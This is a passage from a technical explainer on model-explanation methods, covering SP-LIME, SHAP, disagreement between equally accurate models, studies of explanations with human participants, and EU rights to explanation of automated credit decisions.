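| | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Bible" | "Re" | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Post 2 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Post 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Post 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Importance** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

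The column for "Posting" adds up to 0.81, so its importance is the square root of that, 0.9. Post 1 covers "Posting", "Host" and "God", whose importances add up to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3.

Checking every set is impractical for a large collection, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method always solves it quickly. SP-LIME instead chooses greedily, at each step adding the document that raises the coverage most. With a budget of two, it picks post 1 first. Post 2 would then add nothing, although "Posting" has its largest weight there. Post 3 would add 0.4 for "Re", and post 4 would add 0.5 for "Bible", so SP-LIME picks post 4 and reaches a coverage of 2.8. Posts 3 and 4 would have been a better choice, since together they cover all five words and reach 3.2.

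The greedy choice always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that the more documents are already in the set, the less a new one can add. Let $C^*$ be the coverage of the best possible set of $B$ documents. Adding all of those documents to the current choice would raise its coverage to at least $C^*$, so at least one of them must close $1/B$ or more of the remaining gap to $C^*$ by itself. The greedy step picks a document that does at least as well, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/B$ of the gap. After $B$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/B)^B$ of $C^*$ is missing, which is never more than $1/e$. For a budget of two, the bound is 75%, and SP-LIME reaches 87.5% in the example.

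### What coverage leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the coverage score, and a selection with a high score can still miss things a reader would want to know. In the example, the reader sees posts 1 and 4 and never learns that the classifier uses "Re". "God" counts in full once SP-LIME has chosen post 1, although its weight there is only 0.06.

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that local scores are noisy, so the importance score, which adds them up, favours frequent words that are irrelevant to the model. A word like "the" can collect enough small random weights to look important. Taking the square root of the total reduces the differences between words but doesn't change their order. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) compared ways of combining local explanations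 and found that LIME's importance score did not reliably represent the model's overall behaviour.

SP-LIME is also slow because it needs a LIME explanation for every input before it can choose any, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes. At LIME's 2016 speeds, explaining 1,000 documents takes up to 50 minutes for a large random forest, and explaining 1,000 photographs takes about a week for the Inception network. Images are also harder to compare, since a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another, so the matrix has no obvious columns. Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open.

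A more basic limitation is that a set chosen for variety is not a representative sample. Ribeiro later studied this with Zhou and Shah in *ExSum* (2022). They drew 1, 10 or 30 Shapley-based explanations of a sentiment classifier's predictions, either at random or by submodular pick. They used fixed recipes to turn these into general claims, which they checked on 1,910 other sentences. With ten explanations, only one combination of claim and recipe was right more than 80% of the time, and it came from random picks. Submodular pick generally produced less accurate claims because it under-represents common words.

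In one of their examples, "memorable" had a weight of 0.48 in a review. This suggests that more positive words, such as "flawless", have weights at least that high, but only 3.1% of them did. Zhou and colleagues did better with nine rules based on explanations of 300 sentences. The rules were right 89.4% of the time on new sentences, but they took about three hours to write, and most allowed such wide ranges of weights that they predicted little.

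A few well-chosen explanations can show that a model uses a certain word, and if that word is "Posting", this may be reason enough to reject the model. But they don't reliably show how often the model uses the word or how it treats words of that kind in general.

In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) instead choose the few surrogates that together best reproduce the classifier across the whole dataset. This works because a linear surrogate can make predictions for inputs other than the one it was fitted to. They also choose greedily, with the same 63% guarantee. On several datasets, five surrogates chosen from 500 reproduced the classifier on new data about as well as all 500 did. On income data, the method matched or beat SP-LIME, both in reproducing the classifier and in the share of inputs for which at least one surrogate was accurate enough.

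On the same income data, however, a single linear model for the whole dataset had a lower average error on new inputs than even the full set of local surrogates, but it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the inputs. Seppäläinen and colleagues ran only computational tests and did not test whether people judge a model better after reading the five surrogates.

### Choosing between two models

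Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with simulated users, on reviews of books and DVDs. They added ten artificial features. In the training and validation sets, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other, so a model could use it to predict the class. In the test set, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes and was useless for prediction. They then repeatedly trained pairs of random forests until the two forests' validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but their test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so that validation accuracy could not be used to identify the better forest.

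The simulated user read $B$ explanations for each forest and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them. It distrusted a prediction if removing the marked features changed the surrogate's output, and chose the forest with fewer distrusted predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest most often, and its advantage over random picks was largest when the user read only a few explanations.

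This shows that the explanations contained enough information to make the choice, at least for a reader who recognises every bad feature and never misreads a weight. Real readers are less reliable, and language models might be more realistic substitutes for them. However, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that language models' judgements of explanations differed significantly from people's on most measures. The models tested did rate LIME's explanations above no explanation, but the study concluded that they could not yet fully replace human judges.

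The next experiment used people and the newsgroup classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the same kind of model again on a cleaned version of the posts, from which they had removed many of the features that don't generalise. To see how both would do outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity:

| | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
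|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the newsgroup test results would pick the original classifier, which does little better than chance on the web pages. The cleaned classifier does better there but still misclassifies almost a third of them.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each explanation had at most six words. Each combination of explanation method and pick method had 100 participants. Most participants chose the cleaned classifier in every condition. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 75% chose it with LIME and random picks, and submodular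 pick raised that share considerably.

All participants saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the posts and predictions alone. The comparison between pick methods doesn't need a group without explanations, and it is the better-supported result. The task also suited the participants, because "Host" and "Re" look out of place to anyone asked to tell atheism from Christianity, and the alternative model already had many such words removed.

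### Removing words over three rounds

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people like these could repair the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten-word explanations and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Retraining without the marked words gave ten new classifiers, one per worker. Five more workers repeated the process for each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

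Average accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers removed words, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, or just under 11 minutes for three rounds. Workers removed about 200 words per classifier with SP-LIME and 157 with random picks. At least half of the workers removed 174 of those 200 words, and all of them removed 68.

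This is probably the best evidence in the 2016 paper, because it measures accuracy on data from another source rather than anyone's opinion of the model. The agreement between workers is harder to interpret. It shows that they had similar ideas about which words are irrelevant to religion, and those ideas happened to be right for this task. They would presumably also have agreed to keep a word that looked relevant but predicted the class only in the newsgroups.

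### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known of these experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. They picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

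The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two misclassified photographs showed a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the image patches that led to each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

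| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The number of students who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, a large change for such a small group. But part of the increase may come from the procedure, since the students looked at the same photographs twice and the repeated questions may have suggested that they had missed something. A second group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how much of the increase came from repetition. The photographs also provided clues, since both of the classifier's errors suggested that it was relying on snow, and seventeen students already distrusted it before they saw any explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analyses several human studies, recommends first testing people without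 explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that add to what people can already work out.

Recognising the shortcut also did not always lead students to distrust the model. In the end, three students still trusted the classifier but only two failed to name the background, so at least one student who named it still trusted the classifier.

The experiment is therefore evidence only that LIME's patches helped trained people confirm a planted fault that they could see and name. It does not show how often LIME would uncover a fault that nobody had planted or that looked like a reasonable feature.

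### Later experiments with people

Colin, Fel and colleagues supplied the missing comparison groups in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They recreated the husky and wolf task with 242 crowd workers, each of whom saw at most one kind of explanation. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of the visually striking parts of each image, which did not depend on the classifier. In each of three rounds, the workers studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so being able to tell wolves from huskies did not help workers predict its answers.

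In the last session, workers without explanations predicted the classifier's answer correctly 62.9% of the time, and those with the irrelevant maps 61.4%. Workers given Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activity to mark important regions, reached 84.1%. Those given occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect, reached 78.1%. These findings agree with the 2016 result and remove the doubt about looking twice, although Colin and colleagues did not test LIME.

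Colin and colleagues found that none of the six attribution methods helped people predict the classifier's answers on another task, where it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. They suggest that attributions show where the classifier's evidence is but not what it is. People can easily interpret highlighted snow, but a highlighted ear could mean that the classifier used the ear's shape, size or colour.

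*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), the closest follow-up for text, tested LIME itself, with less encouraging results. People saw a text that two neural networks had given the same label, along with the three most influential words for each network, and chose the more reasonable network. A confident correct choice scored 1 and a confident wrong one −1. LIME averaged −0.02 on Amazon reviews and 0.03 on scientific abstracts, compared with 0.02 and −0.11 for randomly highlighted words. On the reviews, no method was significantly better than random.

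LIME scored about 0.7 when other participants guessed the predicted class from its words alone, so the words carried some information about the prediction. But they didn't show which network was worse. The worse network for reviews had stopped training early, so it probably had no equivalent of "Posting" for people to notice. Participants comparing the networks also judged from one text, while those in the newsgroup experiment had six.

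In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine-learning experience a similar choice between two image models. One model detected buses and trains, while the other had learned from mislabelled photographs to detect cars, vans and trucks. Participants judged which model would be right about a given image. They were correct 67.8% of the time without explanations and between 48.9% and 80.0% of the time with various kinds of heatmap, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even with artificial heatmaps designed to point to the right answer, they scored only 75.6%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it provides little evidence of one.

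Strange explanations don't reliably make people distrust a model either. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants saw attributions for a model that relied on image backgrounds. Most said the attributions did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they still did not reject the model as clearly as models with other faults.

More recent work shows that trust can rise when it should fall. In July 2026, Correll, Havens and Nourani published *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, an experiment with 83 people. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. All participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group also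 saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

The information on the screen was all true, but it didn't reveal what the model was doing, and nobody in any group worked out the whole rule. People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 raised possible problems with race or gender, more than in either other group.

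This doesn't contradict the husky experiment, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the rule. But it means that the number of students who trusted the husky classifier fell from ten to three because of what LIME's patches showed about it, and that explanatory material alone will not make people more careful with a bad model.

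## Equally accurate models that explain the same decision differently

Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that models with nearly identical performance often rely on different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. For example, a bank might train a tree-based model and a linear model that are about equally accurate and both refuse the same applicant. Unlike the two newsgroup classifiers that the crowd workers compared, these models may not differ in quality. The bank will use only one of them, so the reasons it gives the applicant may depend on a choice that accuracy did not settle.

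### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Much of the research on this uses SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. The attribution for feature $i$ is

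$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings.

In any single order, the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The same holds for the averages, so exact SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

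The three-word newsgroup classifier from the section on LIME gives "Atheism" a probability of $0.2 + 0.5P + 0.1H + 0.1PH - 0.1G$, which is 0.8 for a post that contains "Posting", "Host" and "God". With all three words removed, the probability falls to the baseline of 0.2. The words can be put back in six orders. "Posting" adds 0.5 in the three orders where it comes before "Host", and 0.6 in the three where it comes after, because the interaction term $0.1PH$ is then added too. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.55. "Host" adds either 0.1 or 0.2, which averages 0.15, and "God" always adds −0.10. The three values sum to 0.60, which is 0.80 − 0.20.

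LIME's equal-weight surrogate had the same three coefficients as SHAP, but only because this classifier has no interaction among all three words. If the classifier added a bonus only when all three words occurred, SHAP would give each word a third of the bonus and the LIME surrogate would give each a quarter. LIME also fits the constant term, which is 0.175 here, while SHAP fixes it at the baseline of 0.2.

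Computing Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since 20 features form more than a million sets. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to perturbations, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients approach the Shapley values. TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees.

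### What stands in for a missing feature

An analyst can delete a word from a post, but every loan applicant has an age. SHAP therefore has to fill in the features outside $S$, and there are two common ways to do so. The marginal version draws their values from the dataset without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

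The marginal version may fill in 30 years of employment for a 20-year-old applicant. The conditional version won't, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which is hard when there are many features.

The choice matters most when features are correlated. Suppose a lender records every applicant's income twice, once from the application form ($x_1$) and once from the applicant's bank ($x_2$), and the two entries have always matched. On a scale where the average income is 0, an applicant has an income of 1. Model A's score is simply $x_1$. Model B's score is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The two models have given every past applicant the same score, but their attributions differ:

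| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for this applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal SHAP values (form, bank) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Conditional SHAP values (form, bank) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For a linear model, the marginal values are $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $w_j$ is the model's weight for feature $j$. In the conditional version, whichever of the two features comes first reveals the other and receives all the credit, so each gets half on average.

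Only the marginal version shows that model A ignores the bank's entry. This would matter if the entries ever differed. With 1 on the form and −1 from the bank, model A would still return a score of 1, but model B would return 0. But the marginal version computes its numbers by running the models on applicants with mismatched incomes. No such applicants have ever existed, and nobody has tested either model on them.

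### Same label, different ranking

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) measured how often models that give the same label differ in the features behind it. The study covers 24 datasets from 16 fields, including medicine, credit and criminal justice. For each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model (logistic regression), with three random seeds. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. The comparison used only test inputs that all five models had given the same label, on average 68.3% of the test inputs.

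The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two attributions put the features in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Anything below 0.5 counted as substantial disagreement. Of 93,510 comparisons between two models on one input, 35.4% fell below 0.5 and 18.0% fell below 0.3. The average agreement depended heavily on whether the two models came from the same family:

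| | SHAP, 24 datasets | LIME, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| A tree-based and a linear model | 0.415 | 0.580 |

In one test on census data, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class for 200 people, but the top three features differed for 199 of them. They were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression model. But the "relationship" column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost may be getting much the same information from that column. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the top feature for people whom both models rated high-risk was prior convictions with XGBoost and age with logistic regression.

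Interactions are one reason the families differ. A linear model can't make one feature's contribution depend on another's value, but a tree can, by splitting on "Posting" and then on "Host". In the newsgroup example, the linear model $0.175 + 0.55P + 0.15H - 0.10G$ gives all eight versions of the post the same labels as the original classifier does. For the version with "Host" and "God" but no "Posting", the original classifier's SHAP values are 0.10 for "Host" and −0.10 for "God", so the two words cancel out. The linear model's values are 0.15 and −0.10, which makes "Host" the more important word. The original classifier gives this version a probability of 0.2, and the linear model gives it 0.225.

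The March study allowed for the same thing, because it matched models on labels and not on probabilities. Two models may both refuse an applicant, one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, and there is no reason to expect their attributions to match. The models also weren't equivalent across a whole dataset, since at least one of the five gave a different label on nearly a third of the test inputs.

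Another possible cause is the software. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two programs can fill in missing features differently. A check found little random variation in KernelSHAP, but that doesn't rule out a systematic difference. With LIME, which treats every model the same way, the gap between the families was 0.078, compared with 0.261 with SHAP. Thackshanaramana's explanation, that LIME's linear surrogate smooths out differences between models, is plausible, and the two figures also come from different sets of data. Still, it is unclear how much of the larger gap is due to the models themselves.

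Rank correlation also gives weight to the order of features that hardly matter, and a dataset with hundreds of columns has many of these. Disagreement was indeed far more common on a dataset with 856 features (61.4%) than on one with four (12.3%). Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions. The models also disagreed about the most important features. In 76.8% of comparisons, their top three differed by at least one feature, although in only 8.0% did they have no top-three feature in common.

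### Whether the random seed is to blame

Training the same program twice can produce different models, so some of the disagreement might not come from differences between model families. To test this, Thackshanaramana fixed the split between training and test data on 20 datasets and compared XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Their attributions had a correlation of 1.000, with no variation. Attributions from XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on the same splits had a correlation of 0.369, with 61.9% of comparisons below 0.5.

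Thackshanaramana calls this the paper's central result, but it is weaker than it looks. With the default settings used in the study, XGBoost does not sample rows or columns at random, so a new seed normally changes nothing. The perfect correlation probably comes from comparing a model with an exact copy of itself. Neural networks make a better test because they start from random weights. Pairs of them had an average correlation of 0.552, with 34.4% of comparisons below 0.5. Neural networks paired with trees or linear models averaged 0.509, with just under half of comparisons below 0.5. For neural networks, retraining alone produced nearly as much disagreement as a change of model family, which Thackshanaramana acknowledges complicates the account.

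Comparing different tree-based programs is more informative than the seed test, because LightGBM and XGBoost are separate implementations that do produce different models. Their attributions had an average correlation of 0.734, against 0.425 for XGBoost and logistic regression. The random forest's attributions correlated less with those of the other tree-based models, at about 0.6, but still more than any tree-based model's attributions did with those of logistic regression.

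The paper also offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data whenever the true relationship contains an interaction. One step shows that the SHAP values of two tree-based models converge, but it relies on the models making the same predictions and hardly on their being trees. The same step would show that SHAP values converge for a tree-based and a linear model that made the same predictions, which contradicts the theorem, so the paper's measurements are better evidence for the gap than its proof.

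### Several methods on one model

An analyst can also get conflicting attributions from a single model by changing the explanation method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same trained models. According to Thackshanaramana's summary, the attributions differed substantially and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the conflict. Hwang and colleagues (2026) examine a narrower case, in which repeated runs of SHAP on one fixed model give different estimates.

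Two methods can explain the newsgroup classifier differently without either being wrong. SHAP gives "Posting" 0.55 and "Host" 0.15, but LIME with a very narrow kernel gives them 0.60 and 0.20. LIME's figures are the effects of deleting one word from the full post, while SHAP's average each word's effect over the full post and versions with other words missing. An analyst who knows which effect matters can choose between them. Scoring the methods for faithfulness may not help, because Shanklin and colleagues proved that published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

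Choosing an explanation method does not resolve the disagreement between models. In the income example, the marginal version of SHAP correctly produces different explanations for models A and B because the models differ.

### Error or accurate report

Thackshanaramana calls the disagreement between models an "Explanation Lottery" and argues that a model-agnostic method should reflect the data, not the type of model. But even a model-agnostic method explains one particular model, so the explanation should change when the model does. Thackshanaramana also accepts that both COMPAS explanations are mathematically correct.

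On this more favourable reading, two models offer complementary views of the same data. Thackshanaramana rejects it because the disagreement is concentrated on certain inputs. The evidence is a reliability score, the average rank correlation over all pairs of models for one input. Where four models scored above 0.7, a fifth model's attribution agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% where they scored below 0.5. This result is a useful warning, but it doesn't refute the favourable reading, because two models may well use the same features for most applicants and different ones for a few. The score also requires several trained models, and Thackshanaramana derived its thresholds from the same datasets used to test them.

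Vidal and Ferry see an opportunity when many models are equally accurate, because a developer can choose a simpler or fairer one. A lender could use the same freedom to choose the model whose explanations are least likely to provoke a complaint.

The statement "age contributed most to this model's output" can be true of one COMPAS model and false of another. It is an error to treat such an attribution as a fact about the person, since neither model's SHAP values can support the claim that he is likely to reoffend because of his age.

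### Exact scores that mislead

SHAP can also mislead about a single model, even with no estimation error. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example, a regression tree with two features that are each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the top row. The output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1, so changing $x_2$ alone has no effect, but changing $x_1$ changes the output.

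The average output over all four rows, 0.75, is the baseline. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a contribution of +0.25. If $x_2$ comes first, the expected output rises to 1.25, the average of the two rows where $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −0.25. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of these two contributions, zero. $x_2$ contributes 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its value is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$, although $x_1$ is the only feature that could have changed this output.

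Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same scores here because the two features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues also give a classifier example in which the relevant feature again scores zero and an irrelevant one scores −0.5. Unlike the calculation for the regression tree, this one averages class labels numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, which makes little sense if the labels are only names.

SHAP's score of zero for $x_1$ is correct as an average of the feature's effects. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output when nothing else is known and lowers it by the same amount when $x_2$ is known. But people who see a score of zero are likely to conclude that the feature doesn't matter to the decision. The two examples can't show how often this happens with models trained on real data.

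Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores, which keep the Shapley formula but use a logical criterion to decide what a set of features is worth. A set is sufficient if fixing its features' values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. This is stricter than the condition for an anchor because it requires a precision of 1 over the whole input space. In the simplest scheme, a sufficient set is worth 1 and any other set is worth 0. In the regression tree, $x_1$ is sufficient by itself, so it scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

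These simple scores always add up to 1, so they no longer account for the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A guarantee over every possible input is also much harder to establish than an average over a sample, and it covers inputs that may never occur.

Correcting the scores doesn't make them agree across models either. Suppose both income models approve applicants with a score above 0, and each income entry can be anything from −1 to 1. For model A, a form entry of 1 guarantees approval, so the simple scores are (1, 0). Model B would refuse an applicant with 1 on the form and −1 from the bank, so it takes both entries to guarantee approval, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). Marginal SHAP gave these same scores.

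### What a refused applicant can ask for

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight, and it gave her a score indicating very good credit standing. A Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual profiling had led to a refusal. The court also worried that a right to information would be useless if nobody could check whether the information was true.

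The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interpreted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). The Court held that people subject to such automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision.

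The words "actually applied" suggest that attributions should describe one particular model. A lender that used a tree-based model presumably can't meet its duty by giving reasons from an equally accurate linear model, even if those are easier to follow. Even SHAP values for the right model may not meet the duty. If the lender uses model A and reports conditional SHAP values, the explanation gives half the credit to the bank's income entry, which the model doesn't use, so an applicant who gets the bank to correct that entry won't change the decision.

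The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the current text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it can also cover decisions where an employee makes the final choice.

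Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC argues that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful" should also apply to the AI Act. It also argues that an explanation must be good enough for people to recognise a possible violation of their rights and complain about it, a standard that an attribution naming the wrong column would not meet.

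It is not entirely clear when people can start to use Article 86. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027. Those systems include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The omnibus did not amend Article 86 or change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026).

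On its wording, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 also stay outside the Act's high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly after that date, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Someone refused credit by a private lender's system in December 2026 therefore has an uncertain claim under Article 86. Their right under the GDPR is firmer if the decision was fully automated.

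## Summaries of explanations for a whole class

A refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision, but the people responsible for the model also need to know what it generally relies on when it refuses someone or labels a photograph "horse". SP-LIME chooses a few individual explanations for them to read. Other methods combine hundreds or thousands of explanations into one description of a class.

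### What an average hides

The simplest way to combine explanations is to average each feature's contribution. Here are four invented features and their contributions to the probability of one class, over 100 inputs:

| Feature | Contributions | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 in 50 inputs, −0.4 in 50 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | +0.4 in all 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | +0.8 in 5 inputs, 0 in 95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
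| D | +0.04 in all 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Positive and negative SHAP values often cancel when averaged, so a feature that affects every prediction can have a mean of zero, as if the model ignored it. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.8 to a word that occurs in half the inputs, and the analyst uses all of these inputs as the baseline. The formula $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ then gives +0.4 where the word is present and −0.4 where it is missing, so the mean is zero. The same is true of every feature of a linear model when its SHAP values are averaged over the baseline data. If the baseline is the whole dataset and the average covers only one class, the mean is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its average value in that class and its average value in the whole dataset.

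When a feature supports the class on some inputs and opposes it on others, its positive and negative weights can cancel in the average. Averaging absolute values prevents this, but it makes the feature look the same as one that always supports the class. Both averages can also give the same score to a feature that matters a great deal to five inputs and one that matters slightly to all of them, so a shortcut that works on only a few images could look like a weak influence on every image.

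### NormLIME: one image per digit

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, proposed a different average for LIME's weights. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$, and let $E_j$ be the set of explanations that use feature $j$ at all. The feature's score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|} \sum_{i \in E_j} \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}\; |w_{ij}| .$$

The fraction is the feature's share of all the weight in that explanation, so a weight of 0.2 counts for more when the other weights are small. Because the sum is divided by the number of explanations that use the feature, the score measures how strong the feature is when LIME selects it, not how often LIME selects it.

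In the five newsgroup posts from the SP-LIME example, "Bible" appears in only one explanation, with a weight of 0.25 out of a total of 0.55, so its NormLIME score is 0.25² / 0.55, or about 0.114. "Host" appears in three explanations and scores about 0.083. NormLIME therefore ranks "Bible" above "Host", the reverse of SP-LIME's order. Because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a word supports a class or counts against it.

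To describe one class, Ahern and colleagues apply the formula only to explanations of inputs that the model assigned to that class. These inputs form a column of the confusion matrix, so they include inputs that the model wrongly assigned to the class.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a neural network that classified 99.04% of the test images correctly. The result is one image per digit, in which the colour of each pixel shows its score. They then asked Mechanical Turk workers with graduate degrees which of four such images best highlighted the pixels that distinguish the digit from the other nine. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 83 completed surveys:

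| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NormLIME | 939 | 57% |
| LIME | 438 | 26% |
| VarGrad | 151 | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 132 | 8% |

VarGrad and SmoothGrad use the network's gradients on noisy copies of an image. Ahern and colleagues averaged the maps from these two methods over only ten images per digit. For the LIME images, they used the same kind of weights as for NormLIME but combined them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

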